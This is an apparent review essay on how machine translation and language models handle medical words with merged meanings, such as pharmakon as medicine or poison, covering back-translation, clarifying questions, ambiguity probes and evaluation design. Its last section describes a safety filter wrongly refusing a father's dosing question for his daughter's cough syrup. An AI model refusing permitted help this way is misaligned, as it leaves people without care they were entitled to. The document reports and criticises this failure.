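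A clinic could adapt Wang and Hu's idea to find such cases. When a system translates a word on the clinic's list of risky words as "medicine", it could also write the English message with "poison" instead and translate both versions back. If both come back as the mother's original sentence, her message fits either reading, and the nurse needs to know this. The method would need testing, and it could miss a merged word if the language also has a clearer word for one of the meanings. In Ancient Greek, for example, the "poison" version might come back with *ios*, and the system could wrongly conclude that *pharmakon* means only medicine.

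### What doctors catch with back-translation

Mehandru and colleagues tested how much back-translation helps people who have to rely on it. They recruited 65 doctors who knew no Chinese and showed them 28 English sentences from emergency department instructions, each with Google's Chinese translation. The doctors decided whether they would give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with it. For the second decision, 35 of them saw a back-translation, and the other 30 saw a label from a quality estimation program, which judges a translation without comparing it to a human one.

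The quality labels improved the doctors' decisions overall. On a measure that rewards confidence in right answers and penalises it in wrong ones, the average for doctors who saw the labels rose from 11.2 to 19.6, while the average for those who saw back-translations rose only from 7.9 to 8.6. But back-translation was much better at exposing serious errors. For a mistranslation of "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee", 91 per cent of the doctors who saw a back-translation rejected the Chinese translation, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw a quality label. For a mistranslated instruction to start two antibiotics, the figures were 94 and 53 per cent.

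The labels were less useful for such sentences partly because they could be wrong. Bilingual doctors had judged that nine of the 28 translations carried a moderate or greater risk to patients, and the program labelled two of those nine consistent with the English. Doctors who saw a back-translation did worse on good translations, and just 31 per cent of them rejected a faulty warning about painkillers, although the bilingual doctors considered that error only mildly significant.

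The two aids could therefore work together, as Mehandru and colleagues suggest. However, *INVAR-Agri* cites a study of 52 users in which back-translation made people more confident in their translations without improving the translations.

These doctors could recognise errors because they knew what the English original meant. A nurse who receives a translated message from a parent can't read the original or a back-translation into the parent's language. The parent could check the back-translation, but she would see *pharmakon*, the word she used, and have no reason to object. The experiment is good evidence that back-translation helps with a hospital's outgoing advice, but not that it helps with incoming messages.

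Mehandru and colleagues chose some of the 28 sentences partly because they contained words with several meanings, but grouped the results by how risky the errors were, not by whether a sentence contained such a word.

### Counting errors of word meaning

Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, came closest to counting these errors separately. They used Google Translate to translate 500 English sentences into Amharic and 500 into Tigrinya, two languages of Ethiopia and Eritrea. Half came from public health documents and half from hospital records. Native speakers and a doctor who speaks both languages sorted the errors into six types.

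One type of error, called "synonyms", covers words that the program translated in the wrong sense. "Stool" became a chair, "masses" became a collection, and "discharge" from hospital became blood flowing out of the body. Another type, errors with medical terms, accounted for most of the mistakes with a high or life-threatening risk. In Tigrinya, for instance, the program consistently translated "antibiotic" as "insecticide".

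About 47 per cent of the translations from hospital records failed to convey the meaning. The researchers deliberately picked sentences with many medical terms and a wide range of back-translation scores, so this is not a normal error rate. The two types of error, wrong senses and mistranslated medical terms, also overlap. "Stool" and "mass" are listed under both, so the number of errors in each type depends partly on how the researchers classified such words.

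Rewording can repair some of these errors by making a meaning clearer when the information is already in the text. "Progressing", said of a disease, had come out as "improving", and translating through Arabic corrected this because the Arabic sentence removed the ambiguity. Having a language model reword the English first also fixed some sentences, but in one it changed "stump" to "remaining part of your hand", although the original didn't say which limb the patient had lost. When the information is missing, the model may invent it, as a system does when it turns *pharmakon* into "medicine" without evidence.

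The other studies of discharge instructions measured broader qualities. Martos and colleagues and Carreras Tartak and colleagues, for example, graded whole passages for meaning and possible harm. Those grades show how serious a mistake like "poetry" for "sensation" is, but not how often a system picks the wrong meaning when a word has two.

A test of merged medical words could measure this directly. It might work as follows:

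1. **Choose the words.** Start with a list of risky words that speakers of the language have checked, and include only words that they really use for both meanings.
2. **Write three kinds of message.** For each word, speakers write some messages in which the context points to medicine, some in which it points to poison, and some that leave both possible. Other speakers then say what they think each message means. The test keeps the unclear messages, which DTAiLS and similar tests leave out.
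3. **Grade the word separately.** Bilingual speakers record whether the system chose the right reading, chose the wrong one or told the user about both. They grade the rest of the translation or the medical advice separately, so that a misunderstood word doesn't look like poor medical judgment.
4. **Test the other direction.** The system translates pairs of English messages that differ only in "medicine" and "poison". Identical translations prove that it has lost the distinction. Speakers must read the others too, because two different sentences can both be unclear.
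5. **Report each reading separately.** A single accuracy score would hide the mistakes that matter most.

To see why the last step matters, suppose 900 messages are about medicine and 100 are about poison. A system that always chooses "medicine" gets 90 per cent right and misses all 100 poisonings. A system that gets one in ten messages of each kind wrong is also right 90 per cent of the time. It raises 90 false alarms but misses only ten poisonings, so a poison centre would much prefer it.

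The test would also have to be fairly large. To be 95 per cent confident that a system misreads fewer than 1 per cent of clear messages about poison, testers would need it to read about 300 of them without a mistake, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. They could combine messages for several words to reach that number, but a good overall result could then hide one word that the system always gets wrong. Testing the few most dangerous words in each language separately would be safer, even with only 30 messages per word. Thirty messages can't prove that errors are rare, but they would almost certainly expose a system that gets the word wrong half the time.

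## Whether models notice the ambiguity, and whether users can resolve it

A clarifying question can prevent a misreading only if the model notices that it should ask and the user can answer. Older models seldom asked unless told to. Current ones ask much more in medical conversations, although none of the studies below tested them on merged words. Researchers know less about whether users can answer, and "Do you mean fever or malaria?" is a hard question for someone whose language has one word for both.

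### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

*Knowing but Not Showing* used 1,000 general-knowledge questions in English. Of these, 575 had more than one reasonable answer, such as a question about who was president with no date given, and the other 425 were clear. Su and Cardie had ten models answer every question, and another model counted how many answers contained a clarifying question. Separately, they gave the ten models a definition of ambiguity and asked them to judge each question by it. The table shows five of the ten models.

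| Model | Ambiguous questions it judged ambiguous | Clear questions it judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about | Clear questions it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

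No model asked for clarification on more than 4.9 per cent of the ambiguous questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most, but it asked slightly more often when the question was clear, so its requests are not evidence that it noticed the ambiguity.

The models were also worse at recognising ambiguity than the paper's title suggests. GPT-4o labelled 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but it gave most of the clear ones the same label. It used the label only 1.3 times as often for ambiguous questions as for clear ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet distinguished the two better, with a ratio of 1.8.

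The models asked for clarification even less often when they also received Wikipedia passages about the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3 to 0.3 per cent. Giving a model a patient's medical record could have the same effect.

These results are a weak guide to how medical chatbots behave today, because the models are old and the researchers had told them to answer. Also, only one of the study's six named types of ambiguity comes from wording, while the others involve things like an unstated date or two people with the same name.

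### Newer models in medical conversations

How often GPT-4.1 asked for information depended heavily on the setting. It asked for clarification on 0.3 per cent of the ambiguous trivia questions. But in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), where the task invited requests for information, it averaged 8.4 requests in the first round. Across 32 models, the first-round average ranged from 2.6 for Mistral 3.1 Medium to 12.0 for Claude Opus 4.5. Every model asked for less by the third round.

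The newest models also cover most of the questions that a doctor would consider essential. In the simulated consultations of *KlinikeBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol covered 90.8 per cent of them, Claude Opus 5 89.9 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 88.0 per cent. Claude Opus 5, the best model overall, got the diagnosis right in 90.7 per cent of tasks but met all the requirements in only 29.4 per cent. *TeleMedBench* (2026) found that asking more questions brought out more of the relevant history. It also found that models were less reliable on medication than on deciding how urgently someone needed care, which is a concern for a word like *pharmakon*.

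HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI uses to evaluate its models, has a section on seeking context, but a model can score well on it without asking the user anything. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) looked at 453 HealthBench conversations about possible emergencies. In 180 of them, whether the case was an emergency depended on something the user hadn't said. HealthBench gives credit for asking about the missing information, but also for explaining what to do in each case. That is fair, since one reply can sometimes cover every reading, but the score doesn't show whether the model asked.

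*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, on 495 of the context-seeking questions. The summaries earned 35.2 per cent of the points for accuracy and completeness on these questions, compared with 62.0 per cent on questions about emergency referrals. The scores measure what the answers contained, not how often the system asked for more information.

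OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that doctors judged GPT-5.5 Instant to fail to seek necessary context less often than older models did, and less often than other doctors who wrote their answers with unlimited time and internet access. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own product and gives no figure for this particular failure.

A model may ask a question and give advice in the same message. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) tested three models on four cases. In nine of the 12 first replies, the model recommended home care before the patient had answered anything, even though eight of the 12 asked at least three questions about urgency. With an instruction to ask first, no reply gave early advice. The instruction did less to improve which questions the models asked. When a patient first mentioned vomiting, none of the three models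 asked about long-term illness or medicines without the instruction, and only one did with it. Four cases are too few to establish how common these problems are, but they show that a developer can get models to ask before advising with little effort.

Training can also have a large effect. Sayres and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with a version they had trained and instructed to seek context. The ordinary model asked a clarifying question in 8.0 per cent of its first replies, and the adapted version did so in 87.7 per cent.

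A model that asks often may still ask for the wrong things. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, built 5,251 problems for which they knew exactly which facts were missing, and used them to test models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In logic problems, the models almost always noticed that something was missing. But when a problem lacked two facts, they underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it, and no model chose the right pair more than 40 per cent of the time. Models also tended to stop asking too early.

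One set of problems followed diagnostic pathways from medical guidelines and textbooks, in which each finding determines the next question. With pelvic pain, for example, the right examination depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate, even if they eventually collected every fact. In the logic problems, a poor opening question did little harm as long as the next one was useful.

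Huang and colleagues studied missing facts, not ambiguous words, but a message about *pharmakon* can involve both. A model may ask a mother how much her son weighs and then answer without asking what is in the bottle.

Right answers don't prove that a model asked good questions. In an earlier medical test that Huang and colleagues describe, a fairly small model got roughly 60 to 70 per cent of cases right using only the incomplete information. A model that guessed "medicine" and happened to be right would also be counted as a success.

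### Looking for doubt inside the model

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, tried to detect ambiguous medical questions before the model writes anything. They had GPT-4o write a vague version of each clear question from three existing collections by leaving out details, using broader words or adding a mild contradiction.

As a language model reads a question, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a small program, called a probe, to tell from these numbers whether a question was clear or vague:

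score = σ(**w** · **a** + *b*)

Here **a** is the list of activations at the end of the question, and **w** and *b* are values the probe learns. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the system asks for more information before answering.

Given a random pair of questions, one vague and one clear, the probe scored the vague one higher at least 89 per cent of the time, and almost always for some models. The strongest alternative, which relied on prompting the model, did so between 44 and 83 per cent of the time. Using the probe to decide when to clarify raised answer accuracy by an average of 9.48 percentage points.

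That gain assumes a user who supplies every missing detail correctly. Whenever the probe flagged a vague question, the researchers replaced it with the original clear one, without anyone answering a clarifying question. The accuracy test also contained only vague questions, so a system that asked every time would probably have done at least as well. The separation scores are better evidence that the probe can be selective, though it may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style of rewriting.

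Liu and colleagues tested four small models whose activations anyone can inspect. Developers who use a commercial model over the internet usually can't run this kind of probe, because they see only the model's output.

Merged words pose a different problem from the vagueness in this study. The sentence "My four-year-old, who weighs 16 kilos, drank two spoonfuls of *pharmakon* at noon" is detailed, so the probe might well score it as clear. If the model has learned only one meaning of the word, its activations may not represent the other at all.

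The score also doesn't show what to ask. In one example, a user with an itchy rash asked for a treatment, and the score was 0.82. The system asked for the user's age, symptoms, medical history, medicines and recent exposures all at once. Once the user explained that the rash appeared after using a new scented lotion, the score fell to 0.39.

### Choosing a question from medical knowledge

Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, leave the choice of question to a knowledge graph. This is a database of linked facts, such as which symptoms each disease can cause. For a diagnosis, their system works roughly as follows:

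1. It lists the diagnoses that fit the symptoms in the user's message.
2. It looks for a symptom that would separate these diagnoses and asks about it.
3. It removes the diagnoses that don't fit the answer.
4. It repeats this for up to five questions, then passes the message and the answers to a language model.

The language model puts the questions into words and writes the reply, but doesn't decide what to ask. If the graph can't support an answer, the system declines to give one, as it did in 3.4 per cent of the diagnosis cases.

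The researchers tested it with five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 1,034 simulated patients. The models named the exact diagnosis first in 57.7 to 71.1 per cent of cases with the questions, and in at most 11.0 per cent without them. Having the model reword the message before answering helped very little, because rewording can't recover a fact the patient never mentioned.

Exact disease names are a harsh measure of the improvement, since a program that always answered "viral sinusitis" would have scored 29 per cent, more than any model without the questions. For broad disease categories, the models got 75 to 84 per cent right without the questions and 89 to 91 per cent with them. More importantly, the comparison models received no extra information and had no chance to ask for it. The study therefore shows that answers to good questions help, but not that the graph chooses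 better questions than a current model would by itself.

A second test, on whether 487 foods or meals suited someone's health condition, had mixed results. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly approved six unsafe choices with the system and 42 when it answered directly. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number rose from five to 26.

Abbasian and colleagues also show that a model can be consistently wrong. They put two of the diagnosis cases to the models 500 times each. One patient had a viral throat infection, but several of the models that answered without asking questions said "acute tonsillitis" all 500 times. This is a problem for methods such as CircleClar that question a model repeatedly, because a model that has learned only one meaning of *pharmakon* can give it 500 times in a row.

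The simulated patients always answered correctly, with a plain yes or no. Real patients make mistakes, and a single wrong answer can make this system discard the right diagnosis. If a patient had a hypothetical 90 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, the chance of five correct answers would be about 59 per cent (0.9⁵). Asking fewer questions, and asking about things the patient can easily check, would reduce this risk.

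### Understanding a message but still misclassifying it

A model may work out what someone meant and still not act on it. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied 3,156 real WhatsApp messages to a maternal health organisation in India. The messages were in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. Many people had romanised their language, typing it in the Latin alphabet, often with improvised spelling. The models had to label each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or "insufficient information".

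Models' F1 scores were 5 to 12 points lower on romanised messages than on messages in the languages' own scripts. F1 falls when a model misses messages that belong under a label or puts others there by mistake. The table shows two of the errors, averaged over the five best models.

| Messages | Emergencies the models missed | Other messages wrongly labelled "insufficient information" |
|---|---|---|
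| English | 5.3% | 13.9% |
| Native script | 6.5% | 11.0% |
| Romanised | 7.7% | 20.2% |

The models' explanations suggest that they often interpreted the romanised text correctly. One parent wrote "Tika kb lgega isko", which is Hindi for "When will this one get the vaccine?" Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the question correctly in its explanation but labelled it "insufficient information". It labelled a similar question in Hindi script a non-emergency, which was the expected label for both.

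The "correct" labels are uncertain. They came from a vote among GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-80B, three of the models the study also tested. When voting, the models also saw the human expert's reply to each message. When people with clinical backgrounds labelled 300 messages, the vote agreed with them on 87 per cent of the emergencies but on only 47 per cent of the messages they considered too vague. Some of the "insufficient information" answers that seemed to be overuse may therefore have been right.

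That doesn't fully explain the gap between scripts. When GPT-4o first converted the romanised messages into native script, its F1 score rose from 75.3 to 80.1, close to its 81.3 on messages that people had written in native script. A clinic could convert messages the same way before sorting them.

The study is a reason to check the system's final action on merged words as well as its translation of them, because a model could explain correctly that *malungo* may mean malaria and still put the message in the wrong queue. The study also suggests that if a chatbot asked for clarification whenever it chose "insufficient information", people who romanise their language would get nearly twice as many needless questions as those who write it in its own script.

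### Why users may be unable to choose a meaning

People often don't know which details a system needs. Sayres and colleagues describe an experiment in which models identified medical conditions accurately when researchers gave them the full scenario. When members of the public acted out the same scenarios with the models, accuracy fell by more than half. Asking can help, and people are usually willing to answer questions they notice. In Sayres and colleagues' first set of interviews, all ten people answered the questions from the chatbot that asked before giving advice.

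But those participants were Americans answering questions about their own symptoms. "Do you mean fever or malaria?" is harder for a Malawian mother who has written *malungo*, for at least three reasons:

- **The two options may sound the same.** If the system translates both as *malungo*, the question makes no sense. If it uses the separate phrase for a hot body, she may reply that her child has both.
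- **She may not make the distinction.** She may have meant only that the child has the usual illness with fever and shivering.
- **She may not know the answer.** Only a blood test can show whether the child has malaria parasites. If she feels that she has to choose, the system gets a guess that looks like a fact.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) would give a model credit for an adequate request for information even if the patient can't answer it, and would record separately whether the information arrived. That is a fair way to grade a model, but a clinic also needs the separate record because a question nobody can answer delays the advice without improving it.

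### Asking about things the user can see

The system can instead ask about things the user has seen or can check. This avoids asking a parent to make a diagnosis, and the answers often matter more for what to do next. The table gives some examples.

| Message | Question about the meaning | Question about what the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| "My baby has *malungo*." | "Do you mean malaria or fever?" | "Can she drink? Has her body gone stiff or jerked?" |
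| "He drank some *pharmakon*." | "Do you mean medicine or poison?" | "What does the label say? What do you use it for?" |
| "My *hoilla* hurts." | "Do you mean your heart or your liver?" | "Is the pain behind your breastbone or below your ribs?" |
| "My *noga* hurts." | "Do you mean your leg or your foot?" | "Is the pain above or below your ankle?" |

Suppose a mother writes that her two-year-old son has *malungo* and asks which tablets to buy. The system asks whether he can drink, whether he has had a fit in which his body went stiff or jerked, and whether he is hard to wake. She replies that he hasn't had a fit, but he has refused water since the morning and barely opens his eyes. The system tells her to take him to the nearest clinic or hospital immediately and to ask for a malaria test. This advice doesn't depend on what she meant by *malungo*.

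If the mother said her son was drinking and playing normally, an immediate emergency would be less likely. But her answers wouldn't rule out malaria or be enough to determine which tablets to buy, so the system could still recommend a test in places where malaria is common.

The words for signs can be ambiguous too. If the system asks a Tanzanian parent whether a child has had *degedege*, it is asking about a named illness with its own supposed causes and cures. It is safer to ask whether the child's body went stiff or the eyes rolled back. If a bottle has lost its label or the parent can't read it, "Where did you keep it?" and "What did you use it for last time?" may be more useful questions.

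The system should keep the mother's own word alongside these answers. If a nurse will read the message, the system should pass on both *malungo* and what the mother said about drinking and fits.

The system must also reason well from answers given in the user's language. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 180 medical cases in English and French. Four did better in English, by 0.37 to 0.91 points on an 18-point scale. The strongest model, o3, showed no overall difference. The gaps are small, and the models are no longer current. But French has far more text online than Chichewa or Rohingya, so the result may not carry over to those languages.

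There is little direct evidence for asking about signs. The system by Abbasian and colleagues comes closest, since it asks about symptoms and not diagnoses, but it was tested with simulated patients and no merged words. None of the studies discussed here compared the two kinds of question with real speakers of a language that has a merged word. Researchers could do this fairly simply by giving parents both versions of a question, then checking how many could answer and whether the answers led to better advice.

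### Refusing a patient by mistake

A system can also take a merged word in its harmful sense and refuse to help. Suppose a father asks how much *pharmakon* to give his daughter for her cough. The system translates the word as "poison", and a safety filter blocks the question because it looks like a plan to kill a child. The father gets no advice and may have to guess the dose.

Even an accurate filter could refuse many more parents than people planning to poison someone. If one in 100,000 such messages came from someone planning harm, and the filter blocked 1 per cent of the innocent messages (both figures are invented), it would turn away about 1,000 innocent people for each person planning harm.

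None of the studies discussed here counted refusals caused by merged words, so how often they happen is unknown. In the study by Su and Cardie, no model refused more than 1.7 per cent of the ambiguous questions, but those were general-knowledge questions, which seldom have a harmful reading.

Here too, the system can ask what the label says before it decides. If the father says it is a children's cough syrup, the system can help him with the dose. If he says it is rat poison and still wants to give it to her, the system should refuse, warn him that the poison could kill her, and tell him to call a poison centre if she has already swallowed any.
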